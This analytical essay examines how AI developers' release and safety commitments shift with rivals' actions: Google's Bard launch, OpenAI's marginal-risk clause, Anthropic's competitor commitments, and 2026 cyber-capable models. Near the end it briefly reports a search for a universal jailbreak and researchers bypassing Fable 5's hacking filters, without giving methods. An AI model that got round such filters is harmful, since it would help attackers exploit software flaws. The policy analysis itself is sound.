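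Grant and Metz reported that by late December Google's management had declared a "code red" and reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build and release AI products. In Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), Pichai denied having issued a code red himself but agreed that the company had pooled its resources to respond to the moment.

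Google's leaders still sounded cautious. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, told employees who asked about a missed opportunity that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Such remarks made Google's threshold for release appear unchanged in December.

In January 2023, the *New York Times* reported on slides describing Google's plans, in an article republished by Khaleej Times. According to the slides, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and had set up a "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster. Teams building AI would find ways to review their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

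Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. Victor reports in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told the Bard staff to work at "Bard speed". A legal review could now take a day, and staff prepared features in a week rather than the three months they might once have taken.

Some employees who tested Bard called it a "pathological liar" and urged Google not to launch it, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*. In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the *Times* that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions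 and listed further risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Anthropic had released Claude a week earlier, mainly to businesses.

Microsoft was planning a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though the release may have hurried it. Microsoft's ethicists and other staff objected to the plan in writing around May 2022, six months before the release. By then Microsoft had invested $3 billion in OpenAI, with $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021 (Fortune, 2023). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that summer that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it.

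### How Google's threshold moved

Google planned to recalibrate because it was willing to accept more risk in releasing products, rather than because it thought the risk had fallen. In its own analysis, Google found that OpenAI's tools were better at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content in every category. According to Fox Business, Google said it often reassessed the conditions for releasing products and that, with so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

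The change also went beyond chatbots. Google's planned products included a tool for trying on clothes, backgrounds for YouTube videos and an image generator. For many of them, Google lowered its standard from preventing hateful, dangerous and false content to curbing it. A fixed policy of releasing a chatbot once enough other developers had done so would explain Bard, but not looser rules for unrelated products. Google seems to have become willing to release a range of capabilities after fewer releases by others, or after none. However, its image generator still came out much later than Bard.

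According to the slides, Google still prioritized accuracy and safety for its search chatbot and applied the lower bar to other products. The main risks it listed were copyright, privacy and antitrust, which suggests that it was thinking largely about its own legal exposure.

The reported meetings and slides suggest that Google was responding to ChatGPT rather than to earlier releases. Without this evidence, Google's threshold would be much harder to estimate. Its last known refusal to release LaMDA was in May 2022, and BlenderBot 3, Character's chatbots, Galactica and ChatGPT all came out between then and December, so a count of releases alone would put the threshold anywhere from 1 to 4.

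### Lost business or public tolerance

In December, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had not spent much time at the company since 2019, held several meetings with executives about the threat ChatGPT posed to its $149 billion search business. ChatGPT was only a few weeks old, and Google could not yet have lost many customers to it, so the company was acting on losses it expected.

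Pichai later said in NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* that Google's chatbot had not reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product", but that when ChatGPT launched he knew "the window had shifted". Nick Fox, who helped create Google's search engine, was surprised that people embraced ChatGPT although it was slow and inaccurate. *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* (Smith, 2026) reports Fox's view that Google's brand required a competitor to go first. This fairly describes how a developer faces less blame for releasing a product after a competitor has done so. But executives who missed an opportunity have good reason to remember the delay as deliberate, so what companies did at the time is better evidence.

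| Chatbot or model | Opened to the public | What went wrong | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft) | 2016 | Racist posts | Withdrew it within a day |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August 2022 | Racist remarks | Kept it online |
| Galactica (Meta) | 15 November 2022 | Convincing falsehoods | Withdrew the demo after three days |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 30 November 2022 | Factual errors | Kept it online |
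| Bing (Microsoft) | February 2023, with a waiting list | Errors and aggressive replies | Limited the length of chats |
| Bard (Google) | 21 March 2023, to some users | Errors, lukewarm reviews | Kept it online and planned a better model |

Microsoft's two launches make the best comparison. It withdrew Tay within a day, but when Bing's chatbot gave disturbing replies seven years later, Microsoft only shortened the conversations. Either embarrassment had become less damaging or the possible gain had become much larger, or, probably, both. The table doesn't show how much each change mattered. BlenderBot 3 also shows that a company could withstand the embarrassment of a chatbot's racist remarks before ChatGPT.

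Google seems to have moved quickly to release a chatbot because it feared losing business. A company afraid of blame would have waited some months to see how others reacted to OpenAI, but Google's executives were told to speed up less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Fear of blame seems to have had more influence on how Google released Bard. The company called the chatbot an experiment, kept it separate from search, limited the number of users and ran it on one of its smaller models.

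### Whether there was a norm to break

Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, thinks its caution was always commercial. She told *The Washington Post*, in an article also carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. She said ChatGPT might now look like a threat to Google's core business, "so maybe they should take a risk". She also said the people warning of harm had never had any power and were lucky to be invited to a meeting.

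The US Justice Department argued much the same in its antitrust case against Google. Fortune (2023) reported from the trial that Prabhakar Raghavan, who oversaw search, said Google had kept the technology "behind the covers" while gradually developing it. The department, which wanted to show that a monopolist innovates only under pressure, argued that this hesitation ended once Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public. That chronology is slightly off, because ChatGPT's release had been enough to prompt Google's code red. Reporters described the code red in December, before Microsoft announced its new investment in January and its chatbot in February.

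On this view, OpenAI broke no norm by releasing ChatGPT, which revealed a demand that nobody had measured. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, and ChatGPT added training for conversation and a free website. When asked in March 2023 whether OpenAI had been reckless, Pichai said he didn't think so, but Google had opened Bard ten days earlier, which would have made it hard for him to say otherwise.

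Gebru's explanation fits Google's leaders better than its staff. The reviewers who tried to stop Bard had sincere objections, and similar ones had helped keep Meena from the public when Google had little to lose by withholding a chatbot. By March 2023 it had much more to lose, and the objections no longer prevailed. The episode is weak evidence that a shared norm had collapsed, because the reviewers had not changed their minds about what Google ought to do.

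Outside critics did not become more tolerant either. Soon after Bard opened, more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI, and Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. Most of those who criticized Google for holding back thought it was wasting its lead. David Ha, a researcher who had recently left Google, warned that if the company didn't "start shipping" it would be remembered for training engineers who deployed the technology elsewhere.

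## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

Google never published its conditions for releasing a chatbot, so the evidence about them comes from slides, recordings and employees' recollections. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published such conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if another developer built or released a dangerous system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay only if its rivals are far behind or are careful themselves.

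Anyone can compare a company's written conditions with what it later does, which partly answers the objection that analysts can only guess at thresholds afterwards. These conditions mostly concern the safeguards a developer needs before it builds or releases a model. But loosening them can bring a release forward, because a developer that can't meet its own requirements has to withhold the model.

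### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys either kind of model, and also while it develops a Critical one.

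A section headed "Marginal risk" covers the possibility that another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
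- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's clause is close to a threshold of 1, since one careless rival is enough. The rival need not have released its system, though OpenAI would find it hard to confirm much about a model that only the rival's staff can use. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements but does not oblige it to. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the clause, likewise says only that the company "may adjust" them.

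OpenAI added the fourth condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". If every developer obeyed it, no race could start, because none could use the clause to drop below the least protective developer. The condition offers less protection if one developer ignores it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a careless rival's stop 50. OpenAI could let its own fall to 51 and still be more protective, although almost ten times as many attempts would then succeed. Only the second condition limits such a drop, and OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

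OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI attached none of the four conditions to this step. It promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but may summarise or redact it, so a rival's release could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without outsiders learning of it.

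The clause survived at least the first of OpenAI's rule changes in 2026. In May the company published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union, but it said that the earlier framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new rules sound stricter on this point. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it without further safeguards, and the passage on mitigation makes no exception for a rival's conduct. OpenAI may still use "insights from other deployed models" when it assesses how large the risk is.

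In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company was by then rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before training continues. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 clause is presumably still in force, but the company does not seem to have invoked it.

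### What Anthropic gave up

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But under a note in that version, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. On paper, Anthropic therefore had something close to a threshold of 1 before OpenAI wrote its clause, although version 3.0 of the policy later described the old commitment as independent of what rivals did.

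Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. The two lists differ little for models that could help a science graduate make known weapons, where Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. The difference is large for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of these models make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do security research, keep thorough logs of its development work, test its models and publish reports on their risks.

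Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in a post published the same day:

- Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first.
- A single company might find the safeguards for later models impossible. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a research institute, which calls its highest standard for protecting a model's weights "currently not possible".

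Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

The third reason is the strongest, and it would hold to some extent even if Anthropic had no rivals, because a company that has made a promise it cannot keep must either break it or stop indefinitely. But in the policy, Anthropic justifies the change mainly by competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on what it expected rivals to do rather than responding to a first defector. OpenAI did the same in 2019 when it took likely copies of GPT-2 into account.

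### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic made three promises in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". They differ in what Anthropic must know about its rivals for each to apply and in what it would then do.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its significant lead |
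| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

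The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when several developers have highly capable models and one competitor is careless, which is the case most like the earlier races. Both of its promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has no competitors at the frontier or all of them are careful.

A shortage of evidence can also stop Anthropic's second promise from applying. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors with such models, all of them careful, and an 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, it will have strong evidence about all four only 41 per cent of the time, so the promise would fail to apply more often than not even though every competitor was careful. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before it loosens its safeguards, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful. When developers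 know little about each other's safeguards, therefore, only OpenAI's rule favours restraint.

Version 3.0 also sets a high bar for "highly capable", linking the term to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Being very good at hacking would not be enough for a model to qualify, so these promises would not by themselves have required Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview later that spring.

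Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. The three triggers stayed the same, but the text around them changed in two important ways. In April, after readers pointed out unclear wording, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and said this had always been true. In July, Anthropic wrote in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. This is a statement of intent, and outsiders could not easily show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause.

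The other change was to the threshold for automated research. By July a model met it if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in pace for reasons that probably included automation. If a normal year increased the effective scale of training ninefold, a year at double the pace would increase it 81-fold. Anthropic decided that the second test would not be met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. This makes sense for a rule meant to catch runaway progress, but AI could be doing much of the research before either promise to delay could apply.

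Other developers have written comparable conditions. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is vaguer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's wording because it doesn't specify how many developers would have to do so or what evidence would count. In its framework from the same month, Meta said it would consider whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a capability that people could already get elsewhere would count for less.

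### Does pausing alone help the least careful?

Anthropic's argument depends on whether a careful developer's customers switch to careless developers when it pauses. In a hypothetical market of 100 users, a careful developer serves 30, each causing one unit of expected harm, and careless developers serve 70, each causing two, for a total of 170. If the careful developer pauses and all its users switch, expected harm rises to 200, about 18 per cent more. If those users wait instead, it falls to 140, about 18 per cent less.

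The earlier cases lend the argument some support. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. While OpenAI withheld voice cloning, people could get a cloned voice from companies that barely checked for consent. However, if a developer held back a model that was clearly better than anyone else's, its users would have no equivalent to move to. Anthropic's first promise to delay is meant for that situation.

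Anthropic also worries that a developer that pauses can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence other developers. But it credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. If other developers copied Anthropic when it made commitments, they might also copy it when it drops them.

### Telling rivals that you will follow

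Critics can fairly object that rivals can learn from a published clause of this kind that others may follow if one developer defects. Whether this encourages defection depends on why the rivals are holding back.

The clause should discourage a rival that wants the market to itself. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a credible promise to match any defection removes the chance to defect alone. The rival must then choose between mutual restraint, which gives it 3, and mutual defection, which gives it 1, so restraint is the better choice. A shop's promise to match any competitor's price can have a similar effect, since a competitor has little reason to cut prices if doing so would gain it no customers.

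The clause is likely to encourage a rival that fears blame for a release, because the rival can expect other developers to follow soon and can point out that even the cautious ones had planned for this. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment, which reduces this encouragement slightly because the acknowledgement would identify another developer's safeguards as inadequate. The clause is also a weak deterrent, because OpenAI has said only that it could lower its safeguards, and a rival with poor safeguards would lose few customers if OpenAI's became slightly less strict.

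A company can hold a norm of restraint even if its commitment depends on what rivals do. In Bicchieri's account, norms rest on conditional preferences, such as a developer's preference to be careful as long as others are. But if one careless company out of ten is enough to release the other nine from their commitments, the norm is very fragile, even if those nine hold it sincerely.

### The marginal-risk argument

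Both companies' conditions rely on the idea that restraint achieves less once someone else has made the same harm possible. Commey built a formal model of this in 2026. A developer already has a model that people could use for attack or defence, and it can choose among four policies:

- controlled access;
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release;
- open weights with default safeguards;
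- open weights with minimal restrictions.

If the developer restricts access, other people look for a substitute. They may steal the weights, build their own model, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's release. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of success over time, at a rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). An immediate release therefore adds, on average,

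ΔC = q e^(−λt)

to what the group can do at that date, where q is how useful the capability is to the group.

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, release has added 39 per cent of the capability's full value for the attackers and 50 per cent for the defenders. For opportunistic attackers, who would hardly ever find a substitute themselves, it has added nearly 100 per cent. A company that says "attackers already have this" therefore needs to specify which attackers, because a foreign intelligence service might gain little from a release that greatly expands what an amateur can do.

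In a simplified version of the model, the case for broad release always gets stronger as sophisticated attackers find alternatives faster. Sometimes release becomes better than control once they find them fast enough. But if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, or the loss from being unable to recall the weights is large enough, control stays better at any speed.

Early access for defenders works only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

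P = [μ / (μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), a full year of early access succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and extending it for ever would barely help. With Commey's main values (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), and the 1.72-year head start that the model then recommends, the figure is 72 per cent.

At those main values, early access for defenders did best, slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Commey then varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 7 per cent. Commey stresses that these percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. They also depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access,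 for example, did best in 8 per cent of combinations with narrow ranges and 32 per cent with wide ones.

The model clarifies what OpenAI's second condition means but gives little help in applying it. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute and how many attackers would depend on an easy public release. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but a popular open release would reach both groups on the same day. Finally, it ranks policies by their effect on society, whereas a company would also consider its own revenue, which could lead it to restrict too much or too little.

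### How small steps add up

Commey models a single decision, but the formula also shows why a series of releases can be self-reinforcing, since each developer can truthfully say that its release matters less than the one before. The rates at which people find substitutes from different sources add up, so each rival's release raises λ for everyone. If each release raises λ by 0.5 a year and no other source exists, a release that follows one rival's adds 61 per cent of the capability's value over a one-year horizon. A release that follows two adds 37 per cent, and one that follows five adds 8 per cent.

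Total harm has a ceiling if every developer releases the same capability, but not if each model is slightly more dangerous than the last. Suppose developers agree that an increase in risk of less than 5 per cent is not meaningful, and each new model adds 4 per cent to the risk from those already available. After 20 releases the risk has more than doubled, though every developer has followed the rule. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 followed this pattern on a small scale.

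One remedy is to use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's 2026 rules partly do this. For biological and chemical weapons, they measure how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's July policy defines one of its thresholds for such weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Against a fixed baseline, the twentieth release in the example counts as a 119 per cent increase rather than 4 per cent.

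Comparing a model with a fixed 2021 baseline can lead a developer to withhold it when doing so no longer protects anyone. That comparison shows whether the industry as a whole has made the world too dangerous, which no company can do much about alone. Comparing the model with what is available today shows what one more release would change, which a single company can control. OpenAI uses both comparisons, since its Safety Advisory Group also weighs current rival deployments.

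### From lone to joint restraint

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that AI developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

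Other chief executives agreed within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as writing that "we need to pace the frontier" and Elon Musk that "Dario is right". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed on the need for a slower pace. Agreeing committed them to little, because none of these statements specified how much slower anyone would go. Anthropic was also a major customer of Musk's data centres, so he had some reason to be friendly.

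Amodei made one promise that did not depend on rivals. He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees so they could check safety procedures and report incidents. Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators access too. Anthropic announced in October that six staff of the evaluator METR had such access, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in November. This is a modest example of one company's restraint spreading to another. Outside access may also make the written conditions more workable, since Anthropic can't have strong evidence that its competitors are careful unless someone independent can check.

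Critics saw self-interest in the essay. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. A slowdown would benefit the leading companies, especially if it restricted smaller developers more. But it would also cost the leading companies revenue, and the danger could be real even if the essay was self-interested.

On 30 November, OpenAI made a more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each capability threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence"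 than surrender human control over the future.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company did not say where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI reasoned, much as Anthropic did in February, that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, but if several apply the same rules, each knows what the others must do. OpenAI had recently paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said this had hurt its competitive position.

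These proposals concern how fast developers build models, while most earlier restraint concerned what they released. If the proposals succeeded, fewer companies would have a capability they were afraid to release. Someone would also have to verify compliance, because rivals can see a product launch but not a training run.

Competition law limits how far companies can agree on restraint by themselves. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among the leading developers to delay their products could well count as one. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

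This gives companies a reason to publish conditions instead of signing agreements. Each can announce what it will do and under what circumstances, then act alone. Even that carries some risk if the announcements look like an invitation to collude.

Legislation would be legally safer for developers, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other, and they may generally lobby for one together. It would also bind a careless developer, while OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix cannot. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block the most advanced ones if they proved unsafe. An American law would not reach developers under authoritarian governments. Amodei wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards first and then seek to coordinate with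 those governments.

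## Claude Mythos Preview: restraint over cyber-capable models in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it lacked adequate safeguards. Six weeks earlier, the company had dropped its general promise not to deploy models without such safeguards. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding security flaws in software and showing how to exploit them, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations that would use it for defence. OpenAI restricted its own most permissive security models that spring. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public.

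Fable 5 has filters that divert hacking requests to a weaker model, so restraint may not have ended. Both companies offer less filtered versions only to users they have vetted. Whether either has released the capability therefore depends partly on how well the filters work. Neither company gave a rival's release as its reason for going ahead.

### What Anthropic withheld

In tests, Mythos Preview found flaws, some of them decades old, in every major operating system and web browser, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similarly capable models within six to 18 months. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before then, so it was already planning for its rivals' releases.

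The company named the scheme Project Glasswing and at first gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists prices of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produces, though the company also promised up to $100 million in free use. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company then added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications.

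Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. It had been testing the model internally and with an even smaller group, whose feedback persuaded it to launch the model this way. So Anthropic may not have cancelled a public launch, but it still chose not to release a capability it had, and it said it was waiting for safeguards.

### Whether OpenAI copied the restraint

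The order of the announcements suggests that OpenAI restricted its models because Anthropic had done so, which would be a cascade toward restraint rather than release. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. On 30 April Sam Altman announced that a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would go to "critical cyber defenders" within days (Çelebi, 2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview on 7 May.

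But OpenAI had started its programme for vetted users, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 7 April, Axios cited a source saying that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model and would offer it to a small set of companies through that programme. A restriction that OpenAI had planned before Anthropic's announcement can't have been a response to it. The two companies were reaching similar capabilities at about the same time and had similar reasons to worry, which explains most of the resemblance between their restrictions. Anthropic's announcement may still have affected the timing of OpenAI's, or made customers more willing to accept identity checks.

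OpenAI also disagreed with Anthropic about who should have access. It wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, partly through automated identity checks, whereas Anthropic had picked its partners by hand. By June Anthropic was planning a programme that security organisations could apply to join, which is closer to OpenAI's approach. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Google, too, offers a more permissive version of its Gemini model only to vetted defenders. The three companies have ended up with much the same policy, but OpenAI and Google did not simply copy Anthropic.

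### Who released first

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, a little over two weeks after Graham predicted a wait of at least six months. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of security exercises. The public version had strict guardrails, so ordinary users could do less with it than the test results suggest.

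If release means offering the public a filtered model of roughly this strength, OpenAI defected first and Anthropic followed almost seven weeks later. Neither company has intentionally released a model in the stricter sense of letting anyone use the hacking ability itself. This second definition better fits Anthropic's stated fears. But the first matters commercially, because customers who wanted a very capable model for ordinary programming could buy GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview.

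Anthropic did not cite this competition when it launched Fable 5. It said it had always hoped to release such a model once its safeguards were strong enough, and that they now were. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief testing.

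Anthropic gave Glasswing partners the same underlying model, with the security filters lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Nolan (2026) called the public launch "a considerable step" for a company that had at first thought models of this class were too dangerous to release.

Anthropic's explanation accounts better for how it released the model than for when. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed the necessary safeguards. A week later it launched Fable 5 with safeguards it considered sufficient. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the work must have been well advanced, and the earlier statement may have been out of date or overcautious. But Anthropic also said that it had accepted overly broad filters so that it could release the model sooner. That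 suggests it had a strong reason not to wait. Competition from GPT-5.5 is a plausible one, though no internal document confirms it.

### The government's part

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone, and its restraint was not voluntary for the rest of June.

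Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify some software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find such flaws too. It argued that its safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already in wide use. This argument from marginal risk is the closest Anthropic came to citing a rival's release to justify its own, though it was defending a launch that had already taken place.

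Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer of open-weight models, found the same flaws. That is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little help. But the flaws were easy to find, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and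 their safeguards so they could test both before a broad release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

The order cost Anthropic almost three weeks of Fable 5 sales. It was a sanction in the sense used here, and other developers could learn from it that officials might shut down a model they had doubts about. OpenAI's limited release of a new model on 26 June may have reflected that lesson, but the company had been releasing its security models this way since April. The sanction changed the filters and the government's role in testing, but it did not persuade Anthropic to keep the model private.

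### From Fable 5 to Astra

OpenAI went through a similar sequence that summer with a stronger model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in its safety framework. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. A model at the Critical level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

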